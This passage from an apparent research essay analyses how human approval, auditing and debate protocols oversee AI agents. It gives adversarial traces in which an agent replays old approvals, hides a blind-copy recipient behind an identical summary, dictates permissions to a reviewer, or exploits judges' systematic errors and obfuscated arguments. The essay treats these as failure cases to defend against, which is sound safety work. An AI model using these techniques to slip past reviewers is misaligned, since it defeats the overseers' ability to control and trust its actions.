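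A second approver can refuse what a dishonest reviewer lets through. But if both people must agree, either can block useful work, and there are now two people who might leak information. The arrangement also assumes that the two are not working together and don't tend to make the same mistakes.

The second person must also be able to intervene. In 2015, the copilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines responded by requiring that no pilot be alone in the cockpit, but dropped the rule in 2017. *Applying the Isabelle Insider Framework to Airplane Security* (2020) models an insider to analyse cockpit policies and finds loopholes in their formal specifications.

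A record may show who was responsible for a harmful approval, though it cannot prevent one. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) defines accountability as the ability to identify exactly the parties whose departures from a protocol caused a goal to fail. It looks for the smallest set of parties who could have caused the failure in a comparable run where everyone else behaved honestly. In one example, a hospital lets doctors open any patient's file, because an emergency may require it, but the system accepts only signed requests and logs them. If two doctors separately make improper requests, each is a cause of the violation.

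The choice of which runs to compare can change who is blamed. Suppose a doctor can either sign a request alone or ask the chief of medicine to approve it. The two conspire and use joint approval. If the actual run can be compared with any other, only the doctor is blamed, because the doctor could have done the same thing alone. Künnemann and colleagues avoid this by comparing the actual run only with runs in which the trusted system takes the same steps.

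In the approval procedure, an honest agent would not propose an unacceptable action and an honest reviewer would reject one. If G executes such an action, the definition should therefore assign joint blame to the agent and the reviewer. It would not distinguish a bribed reviewer from a tired one, since both departed from the script. Investigators also can't tell from a signed log whether a reviewer cheated or somebody stole the reviewer's signing key. They would need other evidence, including a record of what the screen displayed.

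The record must also be trustworthy. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used Tamarin to study the public logs of certificates issued to websites. A log returns a signed promise to include each certificate, but a dishonest operator can leave certificates out. The basic system therefore provides accountability only if the operator is honest. Google Chrome adds a check in which some users' browsers send these promises to a separate monitor, which looks for missing certificates. Treitz shows that this check removes the need to trust the operator, while a proposal for parties to compare their copies of the log does not.

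An approval system could do something similar by giving the requester a signed receipt for each decision and having an independent auditor compare the receipts with the log. A dishonest reviewer who deleted entries from the log would then have to explain why they were missing. This would suit reversible actions, such as a change to a document. If someone deleted a database that had no backup, the company would learn who approved the deletion but would still have lost the data.

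## A worked analysis of human approval of an AI agent's actions

Not every reviewer is dishonest, and there are other ways to design an approval besides the simple procedure. This section compares four designs: a plain OK button, a fresh code that appears with the action, a permission that the reviewer states before the agent proposes anything, and approval by two people. The results below come from working through the rules by hand. Nobody has run Tamarin on these models, so the hand check may have missed some failures.

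### The reviewers and the rules

The agent A can propose any action m with any explanation, and it can replay old messages. The gateway G includes a screen that A cannot alter. The reviewer H starts with a request r. The goals are still agreement (G executes only what H saw and approved), intent (every executed action fits r) and single use (one approval permits one execution). The trace records Approved(m, n) only if H received the display of action m with number n before answering.

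The untrained reviewer may still do anything, and the reviewer who slips makes a single mistake. The dishonest reviewer reads every display and knowingly approves something that company policy forbids. The dishonest reviewer also chooses r, so for this reviewer intent means that the action fits the policy.

The reviewer who compares needs a new guideline. ICompare, as Basin and colleagues define it, requires a displayed action to equal one that H had in mind at the start, but H starts with a request and not an action. Under a looser version, H ignores any display whose action does not fit the request:

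`Receive(H, l, P, M) ∧ ⟨'m', x⟩ ∈ M ⇒ ∃ R: InitK(H, ⟨'r', R⟩) ∧ Fits(x, R)`

### A plain OK button

The simplest failure of the OK button involves no human error. H's answer is just "OK", without a number, and G's rule accepts it for any proposal that is waiting. Suppose that A makes two proposals, m, which fits the request, and m′, which does not:

`Shown(m, 1), Shown(m′, 2), Approved(m, 1), Executed(m′, 2)`

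H approved m and G executed m′. This violates agreement and intent. It also violates single use, because no approval has the number 2. Since this happens with an infallible reviewer, it can happen with any reviewer. The earlier finding that agreement and single use hold even with a dishonest reviewer therefore applies only if G can match each answer to its proposal.

Showing one request at a time does not solve the problem. A can wait until G has executed m, propose m′, and deliver H's old OK a second time. A double-click by the reviewer has the same effect, because the spare OK stays in the system until a proposal arrives that it can approve. If the second proposal is the same payment as the first, the company pays twice because single use fails, even though agreement and intent both hold.

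The repair is for the screen to attach the proposal's number to each button press:

`[Waiting(G, n, m), Received(H, G, ⟨n, OK⟩)] —Executed(m, n)→ [Done(G, n, m)]`

An old OK for proposal 1 can no longer approve proposal 2. This takes no extra effort from the reviewer, but G has to keep an accurate record of open requests, including what happens to them when somebody stops the task. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, recommends that stopping a task should withdraw every open request. G would then refuse a late answer. Four of the five systems the study tested wait for an answer with no time limit. Keeping the record accurate is difficult. In five of the approval mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, one approval could take effect twice if somebody restored an earlier saved state of the run.

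Numbering does not help with approval without reading. H can press the button without having taken in anything on the screen:

`Shown(m′, 1), Send(H, OK), Executed(m′, 1)`

All three goals fail again, because H never received the display and so the trace contains no approval. The comparison guideline does not prevent this because it restricts only what H receives, which is also why it could not fix MP-Auth's OK button. A reviewer who knows the procedure but once skips the reading step produces the same run.

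### A code tied to the action

This design borrows the fresh code from the improved version of MP-Auth, so G executes an action only when H types the code displayed with it. As far as the model is concerned, anyone who knows the code has received the action, so agreement and single use hold for every kind of reviewer. Intent still fails with an untrained one:

`Asked(r), Shown(m′, 1), Approved(m′, 1), Executed(m′, 1)`

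Part of the improvement over the OK button exists only because the analysis counts a person who reads just the code as having seen the action. With the comparison guideline, all three goals appear to hold.

H can still break intent by mistake, either by skipping the comparison or by typing the code from the wrong one of two open windows. In the second case, H has seen both actions and typed a valid code for m′, so agreement formally holds even though H meant to approve m. G can prevent this mix-up by displaying only one request at a time, and the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built allows one open request per session. With such a limit, an urgent request may have to wait behind a trivial one.

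The guarantee also depends on the screen showing the whole action. Suppose that H asks the agent to email a report to a manager, the agent adds a blind copy to an outsider, and the screen gives only the main recipient and the subject line. Writing s for the rule that turns an action into a summary, the trouble is that two different actions look alike:

`s(m) = s(m′), where Fits(m, r) but not Fits(m′, r)`

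H compares the summary with the request, correctly finds that they match, and types the code. G then executes m′. Agreement and intent both fail, and even an infallible reviewer comparing the summary with the request would have approved the action. An analyst can easily miss this failure by writing Shown(m′, n) when the screen shows s(m′). Tamarin would then report that agreement holds.

The remedy is to make different actions always look different, which is one of Kodathala and colleagues' requirements. They had no human participants, but they simulated a reviewer who reads the main fields and overlooks some differences at assumed rates. This reviewer let through 20% of attacks when the screen showed only the payee and amount, and 6% when it showed everything. Fuller displays take longer to read and give a reviewer more to object to. AI models acting as approvers refused 16% of harmless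 requests when they saw the full display and none when they saw only the agent's description. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of these refusals, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%.

Even a reviewer who sees the complete command may not know what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves all the code in that file. In 31 of the reports, the approval prompt did not give users enough information about the effects. G could describe the effects instead, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested something similar. Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers the relevant evidence. Stating the consequence as well seemed to reduce unsafe approvals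 further and speed up decisions, though the size of the benefit was very uncertain. Participants who saw the consequence also approved slightly fewer harmless requests than those who saw only the log. The study warns that a confident but wrong description could mislead the reviewer, so the analyst also has to trust or verify whatever writes the description.

The agent's explanation is a further risk. Kodathala and colleagues' proof assumes that the person decides from the trusted part of the screen. When the researchers removed this assumption, Tamarin found a run in which G executes an action that the person had not approved. In their simulations, a reviewer who believed the agent's text let through 54% of attacks even with the trusted display beside it, but only 5% when the researchers deleted the text. Deleting the text is easy, but an honest agent then cannot explain why it proposes an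 unusual action.

### Stating the permitted action first

The reviewer can also go first. G opens a blank form with a new number, H enters an action p, and G later executes a proposal m only if m = p, and only once. Without the number, A could deliver H's permission twice. Because G displays no proposal, agreement here means that G executes only what H stated.

This is close to Phoolproof, the phone login in which the person enters the instruction on a trusted device. G makes the comparison, so H doesn't need to pay attention when the agent acts. Agreement and single use hold even for an untrained reviewer. Breckenridge and colleagues also point out that a button press conveys a single bit, so it shows what the person agreed to only if the display is trustworthy. A person with a keypad that the agent cannot operate can send the whole message, so the display matters less.

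Intent fails with an untrained reviewer if the agent says, "To finish this, please authorise m′", and H types it in. A reviewer who follows the comparison guideline ignores that message because m′ does not fit the request. Intent then holds, provided that an action H thinks of unaided counts as a new request. In this design, H could still enter the wrong folder name by mistake. An honest agent would then propose the right folder, which G would reject, so the mistake would only waste time. An adversarial agent, however, could propose exactly what H had entered.

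The obvious cost is that H has to know and type every action beforehand, which leaves little for an agent to do. A more practical version lets H state a set of permitted actions P, such as "any change to files in this folder". G executes m only if it belongs to P, and intent holds if:

`P ⊆ {m : Fits(m, r)}`

If even one member of P does not fit the request, an adversarial agent can choose that one. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that stayed inside the allowed workspace but did more than the participants had asked. In those cases, P had members that did not fit the request.

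Kodathala and colleagues keep P small. After approving an action, the person may allow similar ones up to a set amount, number of uses and expiry time, but never for a new recipient. They proved in Tamarin that the limits on amount and use hold, though the model leaves out free text such as the body of an email. In a simulated attempt to stretch such a permission to a new recipient, the reviewer who read the main fields made no mistakes, compared with a 20% error rate when each email needed separate approval. For a reviewer who sometimes approved without reading, the attack's success rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered everything that followed.

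Approving a plan is a different design, though it looks similar. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) maps the approval mechanisms in current products, including some in which a person approves a plan. If the agent writes the plan, the reviewer is again judging a proposal, only a longer one. The paper also describes a setting in Microsoft's Agent Framework that makes the agent ask for help when its confidence is low. This may suit an honest agent, but an adversarial one could always report high confidence, and then H would never be asked to approve anything.

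### Two reviewers

Suppose G shows the action to two people, each with a different code, and waits for both codes. G has to check that both codes belong to the same proposal. If it only counts approvals, one reviewer's approval of m and the other's approval of m′ could together release either one.

One careful reviewer is enough to protect intent, whatever the other does. The shortest failing run therefore needs two mistakes about the same action:

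`Shown(m′, 1) to both, Approved(m′, 1) by H₁, Approved(m′, 1) by H₂, Executed(m′, 1)`

Two untrained reviewers can easily produce this run. Two skilled reviewers produce it if they both skip the comparison, which is more likely if each assumes the other has done it. Two dishonest reviewers can produce it by colluding.

The second reviewer, H₂, must also know H₁'s request. If H₂ learns about the task only from the agent's explanation, the agent can describe a request that m′ would fit, and H₂ will approve it. G therefore has to pass H₁'s request to H₂ directly. H₁ may have written the request in bad faith, so H₂ has to compare the action with company policy as well as with the request.

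This design uses twice as much staff time and, like any design with a second approver, risks leaks and blocked work. A reviewer can also still hand the job to the agent, for instance by letting software read and enter the codes. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol "strong" if it resists such delegation. Their phone app keeps the signing key in hardware from which nobody can copy it, and requires a fingerprint or similar check for every approval. A lazy reviewer can still approve everything without reading it, but cannot plausibly claim later that the agent acted alone. The key deliberately has no backup, so anyone who loses the phone has to register again.

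The table shows which goals fail for each design and reviewer. It assumes that the screen shows the whole action.

| Design | Untrained | Compares | Makes one slip | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK without a number | All three: G applies the OK to another request | Same | Same | Same |
| OK with a number | All three: approves unread | All three: approves unread | All three: skips reading | Intent: approves a forbidden action |
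| Fresh code | Intent: copies the code without comparing | None | Intent: skips the comparison or types the wrong code | Intent: approves a forbidden action |
| Permission stated first | Intent: enters what the agent dictates | None, if everything permitted fits the request | Intent: enters the wrong action | Intent: permits a forbidden action |
| Two reviewers with codes | Intent, if both copy codes without comparing | None, if both know the request | None, unless both slip on the same action | None, unless they collude or the other does not know the policy |

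Some of these failures are much easier to prevent than others. Numbering the answers is a small change to software, and every approval system should probably have it. Most of the remaining failures concern intent, and with a single reviewer, the only protection against them is for that person to compare correctly every time.

### When the reviewer does not know the answer

A person can check an action by comparison only if they have a right answer to compare it with. Someone who wants to pay a bill knows the payee and the amount or can read them off the bill, but someone who asks an agent to make a program faster may not know whether a particular change will do so, or whether it will break something else. The guideline leaves out this difference because it has H apply Fits, which is correct by definition.

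A more honest model would replace Fits in H's script with J, the reviewer's own judgement. The analysis of the fresh code then establishes only the first of these statements, and intent follows only if the second is also true:

`Executed(m, n) ⇒ J(m, r) = yes`

`For every m that A can propose: J(m, r) = yes ⇒ Fits(m, r)`

The second statement is a claim about a person, so Tamarin cannot check it. It also has to hold for every action, because the agent chooses which one to propose. If the reviewer would misjudge even one of 1,000 possible actions, the adversary still has an attack trace. Better screens and codes do not help here, because the reviewer has already seen the actual action and considered it carefully. A second reviewer helps only if the two misjudge different actions.

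This situation is common wherever people supervise systems that know more than they do. UK AISI's research agenda starts from the assumption that the model is more expert in the task than the people rating it. Scientific work is an example. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out computational research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. For the rest, a reviewer who doubts a result may have no independent way to obtain the right one. Ding and colleagues contrast this with formal mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm a proof that the reviewer could never have found. The reviewer then only has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted, which they can do.

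A manager who cannot judge a change to a program today may be able to see next month whether it crashes more often. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch results over many tasks and retrain or redesign the system. They add a third layer for enforcing laws and contracts. Approval belongs to the real-time layer. Moving some of the work to the systemic layer makes sense where actions are reversible, but it prevents only future harm. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm they have no real power to prevent. Asking someone to approve actions they cannot judge seems a clear case of this.

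### Auditing flagged work

The same steps work for human auditing, in which a person checks cases that automated filters have flagged. UK AISI's description implies four parties: the AI system, the filter, the auditor and whoever acts on the finding. If the material is sensitive, a fifth party, the redactor, removes or rewords parts of it. The auditor's script is to receive a numbered case, judge it, and answer "harmful" or "fine". The two main goals are that the auditor does not clear a harmful case and does not condemn a harmless one.

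An untrained auditor breaks the first goal by answering "fine" without reading, and a skilled one may do the same after a long run of harmless cases. The audit also needs something like G's numbering to keep each finding attached to the right case. A code inside each file could show that the auditor had opened it, though not that they had understood it, and would take a little extra time per case. A dishonest auditor can knowingly clear a harmful case, and a second auditor would help under the same conditions as a second reviewer.

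Redaction creates the same problem as a summary. If a harmful case and a harmless one look identical after redaction, no amount of training will let the auditor tell them apart, and the auditor will be wrong about at least one. The organisation could let a few auditors see the original material, but then more people would know its secrets.

The comparison guideline is weaker here than in approval, because an approver starts with a request, whereas an auditor often looks at unfamiliar code that somebody else commissioned and may not know what it should have looked like. The institute suggests giving auditors AI tools and testing how much they help. In a ceremony, such a tool is another party, and the analyst has to decide whether it could be wrong in the same way as the system under audit. An auditor who always follows the tool adds nothing to the check, and the agenda includes the question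 of whether people tend to follow this kind of assistance slavishly or ignore it.

### Handing the check to a logic solver

If human judgement is the weak point, a designer might try to use less of it. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model break a request into small factual questions about what an agent did. Software reads the answers from structured records where it can, and the model supplies the rest. The model also writes the rules that connect the facts, in Dafny, a programming language for proving properties of code. Z3, an automatic logic solver, then checks whether the facts satisfy the rules. The solver does not take the agent's explanations as input, so the agent cannot use them to influence its result, though the agent could still mislead the model that extracts the facts.

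In one example, an agent has a budget of $800 for a trip to Paris, and if it books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The bookings are within budget but break the date rule, so the verdict is "unsafe". A person or a language model might well overlook the one-day mismatch.

The method did better than a language model judging the agent's work directly. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, it scored between 90% and 97% on a test of whether agents had made up results, compared with 61% to 71% for the same model without the formal rules. The gain was smaller on complicated bookings and orders, where the model scored 64% to 82% with the rules and 59% to 74% without them. A model with 7 billion parameters could also detect deception by a model about ten times its size more than 90% of the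 time. But these scores measure agreement with a majority vote of three leading AI models. If all three missed the same problem, the test would count missing it as correct.

Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model's two jobs, turning the request into rules and extracting the facts. Their own example contains an error of the first kind. The request says that the hotel must start on the day of arrival, but the formal rule requires only that check-in is not before arrival:

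`has_flight ⇒ checkin ≥ arrival`

A hotel booking that starts on 17 March would satisfy this rule, and Z3 would correctly report that it does, but the traveller would have nowhere to sleep on the first night.

This moves the gap between agreement and intent earlier, when a person may be better able to deal with it. The traveller may not want to check every booking, but knows what the instruction meant and could compare the rule with that meaning before the agent starts. Few travellers can read Dafny, so somebody would have to translate the rule back into English, and that translation could leave something out, just as a summary of an action can.

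## Debate with a judge who makes systematic errors

Debate is another way to reduce how much a person has to judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One AI debater writes the change, and the other reviews it and claims that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The first debater defends the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first debater cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A human judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

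### A computation too long to run

Complexity theory, which studies how much work problems require, describes debate in terms of a computation M that would settle the question if somebody ran it in full. M is usually a tree with the original question at the top. Each claim branches into smaller claims, and a person answers a question at each leaf. If every claim splits into q smaller ones and the tree has d levels of splits, the person answers up to `q^d` questions. With q = 10 and d = 6, that is up to a million.

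Nobody could answer every question in the tree, so the debaters follow one path down it and the judge answers only the question at the end. The hope is that a skilled opponent will choose a path that leads to a flaw if there is one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though nobody plays out the alternatives. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited time can settle some extremely long computations this way.

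These proofs model the judge as a human oracle, a function that takes a question and returns an answer, and they usually define that answer as correct. If people are predictably wrong about something, a debate can work as designed and still return M's wrong answer.

### A limit on how often people are wrong

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving's 2025 post, allows for wrong answers. It describes the human as:

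`H: X → ΔY`

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. H returns a distribution because a person may answer the same question differently on different days. M(H) is the result of running the whole computation with this person at the leaves, and the safety claim is that M(H) is safe. This is demanding because repeating a question helps only with random mistakes, so M has to use other questions wherever H is predictably wrong.

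Irving therefore suggests starting with an ordinary computation that would be safe if H made no mistakes, or only random ones, and adding an assumption about H:

`Pr[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ`

Here μ is a distribution over questions and ε is a small number, such as 0.001. The assumption does not specify which questions people get wrong. Designers can deal with known errors separately.

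Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Under an extra rule, Bob chooses a classifier R that marks up to an ε-fraction of the questions, as measured by μ. Whenever the computation sends the human a marked question, Bob may overwrite the answer.

Suppose the statement is false, but Alice has built her case on questions that people get wrong. Bob can mark those questions and fill in the right answers, so Alice loses. But Bob can also abuse the rule by overwriting correct answers in a sound argument. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that still holds with errors in an ε-fraction of the answers. A win for Alice is therefore good evidence that the statement is true, while a loss may only mean that her argument was fragile. Irving was less sure what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

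### A million questions

The chance of getting a wrong answer depends heavily on who chooses the questions. Suppose X contains a million questions, all equally likely under μ, and ε is 0.1%. People are then wrong about at most 1,000 of them. If they are wrong about exactly 1,000, they will give 64 × 0.001 = 0.064 wrong answers on average to 64 questions drawn at random, and there is about a 94% chance that all 64 answers are right.

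Debaters don't draw questions at random. If they can steer the debate towards the 1,000 bad questions, they need only 64 of them to make every answer wrong, even though the assumption about H is still true. They don't have to intend to exploit people's mistakes, because training rewards whatever wins. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure similarly concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

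Irving's post acknowledges the problem and distinguishes the questions people normally receive from the questions that trained debaters ask them. Developers can always record the debaters' questions, but they may not know the distribution of questions people normally receive. If μ describes the debaters' questions, the assumption rules out all 64 wrong answers. But the assumption is then much harder to justify, because people may never have seen such questions before.

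The overwriting rule deals with steering differently, by requiring Alice's argument to hold even if any 1,000 answers are changed. If she needs all 64 answers to be right, Bob can defeat her by marking one of those questions. An argument that rests on a majority vote can withstand more changes. If every answer supports Alice, she needs at least 2,001 questions so that she is still ahead by one after Bob flips 1,000. If only two-thirds of the answers support her, she needs more than 6,000. The full computation would use all these questions, though a debate might put only a few of them to the judge.

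### A saved copy of Bob

Bob cannot write out the classifier, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving's solution is to use a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff:

1. The debate starts with a question.
2. The system takes a snapshot of Bob, which becomes Cliff.
3. The system draws questions from μ, asks Cliff whether to reject each one, and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. If Cliff rejects a question for the human, Bob may set the answer.

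The system restores Cliff from the snapshot before every query, so Cliff cannot remember earlier ones. The sampling in step 3 takes no human time. In the million-question example, if Cliff rejected none of 3,000 random questions, the developer could be about 95% confident that his true rejection rate was below 0.1%. A Bob who used the full allowance would reject about three of the 3,000, so a practical test would need a larger sample and would have to allow some rejections.

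The difficulty is that Cliff must have a strategy for the whole debate before it begins. Irving thinks it may be possible to build Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but does not know how, because different branches can contain overlapping questions.

### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions have no known right answers to compare with people's answers.

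Irving replied that in some cases people give more accurate answers when they have more time, more expertise or a team. Comparing ordinary answers with these better ones would give developers some idea of ε, provided they also know μ, which Irving concedes is hard. The comparison seems reasonable for mistakes that come from haste or ignorance, but it would not reveal a mistake the experts share.

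Irving also suggested setting ε according to what is competitive. Developers would raise ε until the protocol stopped making progress on the task they care about, then lower it a little. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but people's real error rate may well be higher. If useful arguments survive only when ε is at most 0.05% and people are wrong 0.1% of the time, tuning would not reveal the problem.

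Dai also asked which questions have arguments that can survive the overwriting, and offered a pessimistic analogy. In it, an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop replaces the human, and the debate is about one program, T. The questions relevant to T are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overwrite every relevant one. Alice can then win only if she can prove the answer without the oracle. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was and asked whether Bob chooses the classifier after seeing the question. In the snapshot version, Bob does. In the million-question example, Bob would have complete control over any subject with 1,000 questions or fewer.

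Irving's reply did not address this objection, but later work bears on it. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi study computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. They show that a verifier can check such a computation with a single AI prover and no opponent, partly by spot-checking the answers. They measure this fraction only over the answers the computation uses. This helps Alice, since 0.1% of 2,001 answers is only two, but the developer must then believe that people are rarely wrong about those particular questions.

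Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well for independent mistakes, but if everyone shares a misconception, the majority answer will be wrong too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes the related point that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

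### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can fail even if the judge never makes a mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people acted as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters were evasive at first, so the researchers made everyone state explicit claims and then debate one of those claims. Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous wording and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Cross-examination was meant to stop this by letting a debater question a saved copy of the opponent.

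The researchers had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. For example, a quick test can show that a large number x has factors, although no known method finds them quickly on an ordinary computer. Suppose Alice claims x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. He picks an interval, Alice divides it again, and the debate almost certainly ends at a true claim. The judge correctly agrees with it, and Alice wins.

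Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater might be able to explain to the judge why the flaw is hard to find. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and these arguments looked much like honest ones, which were also long. For an honest debater to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single small step, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

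Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this problem with prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then says whether Bob's earlier estimate for the main claim was too high, too low or about right. She is rewarded if the new probabilities differ from that estimate in the direction she named, and penalised if they differ in the opposite direction. She then picks a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

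Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each part a 25% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, where Bob's estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If she splits that part the same way and picks another true one, the error falls to about 6 points. Her reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains little from hiding the flaw.

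More generally, Bob can produce probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth, using not much more computing power than she does. The computing power he needs grows very quickly with the number of subclaims, so each claim can have only a few. The result also requires debaters of similar ability. In a later comment, Irving explained that the protocol needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows", because a much stronger Alice could use arguments that Bob cannot assess.

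Bob could also attack a correct argument by giving its subclaims low probabilities. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs an argument that is stable:

`If each answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ.`

A small ρ means that minor doubts about the evidence can have only a small effect on the conclusion. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn this claim, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all 99 of its steps to be right, ρ is 99. If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which created an error in the main theorem that three of the co-authors found and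 fixed.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim into parts and states an answer to each. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument. If Alice's claim is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading to another false claim. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question, whereas the older protocol's guarantee holds only on average.

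In a hand-calculated example, each claim rests on a majority of 99 smaller ones, of which 66 agree, and the tree has three levels. The full computation then has 99³ = 970,299 questions. ρ is just under 4, so a single debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/64. Repeating the debate 191 times raises that probability to at least 95%, and the judge answers only 191 questions, one per debate.

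If all the leaf questions are different, this argument would also survive Bob's 1,000 overwritten answers. To reverse the conclusion, Bob would have to flip 17 of the 66 supporting claims at each level, which means overwriting 17³ = 4,913 leaf answers. With only two levels, 17² = 289 would be enough. This partly answers Dai's question about which arguments survive, although the three-level argument uses nearly all of the million questions.

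The new protocol does not protect against human error by itself, because its proofs still assume that the oracle's answers are correct. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol in this framework can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box. They doubt that anyone could avoid this limitation completely, since that would require the ability to "read the code" of a person's judgement, but they think weaker assumptions might help.

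### What human judges got right and wrong

Experiments since 2020 have mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. The debaters, many of them from a university debating team, could show the judges short quotations. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to debate claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views.

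| Experiment | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues, all judges | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges | 71.1% | 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical judges | 69.0% | 64.3% |

The GPT-4 result probably reflects how poorly that model argued. It repeated quotations the judge had already seen, and judges were better at spotting its lies than at recognising its honest arguments. Skilled human advisers were much better at deceiving judges, and did so in 40% of the consultancies in which they argued for the wrong answer.

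In the COVID-19 study, judges were right 63.2% of the time before the debates, and debate improved their accuracy by about seven percentage points. The difference between debate and consultancy was not statistically significant for sceptical judges. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer abandoned it in 8.6% of their debates, compared with 22.9% of their consultancies. Debate can evidently help people who already hold strong views, but judges were still wrong after 30% of debates.

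Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges made mistakes after debates between people. In 46% of these mistakes, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition. More skilful debaters might fix the first problem, but the third could get worse if dishonest debaters also improve. Judges were also overconfident, as they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

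These error rates are far higher than the 0.1% in the example, though they don't measure the same thing. The judges decided whole debates on deliberately hard questions, while H answers only the small questions at the leaves. Few experiments test that part of the theory. Irving has said that follow-up studies lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. The 2023 experiment did not test strong prior beliefs, because its judges began with almost no opinion about the stories. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

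### Human input in a safety case

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an isolated data centre, and the company trains it through debate both before and during its use. The company would have to defend four claims:

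1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing strategy.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent is wrong in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The company has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers are mostly true. Prover-estimator debate helps with the first claim by dealing with obfuscated arguments. The assumption about human input supports the second, because M's answers can be true only if the judgements at the leaves are good enough.

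In this plan, the judge is a model that imitates people, so systematic errors could come from two sources. People may be wrong about the world, and the model may mispredict what people would say. It might even misrepresent them deliberately to help the agent. Random errors should average out during training.

The company could run trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where it knows the right answers. But people who judge mathematics well may judge other subjects badly, they may have biases that nobody has noticed, and it's unclear how low their error rate needs to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

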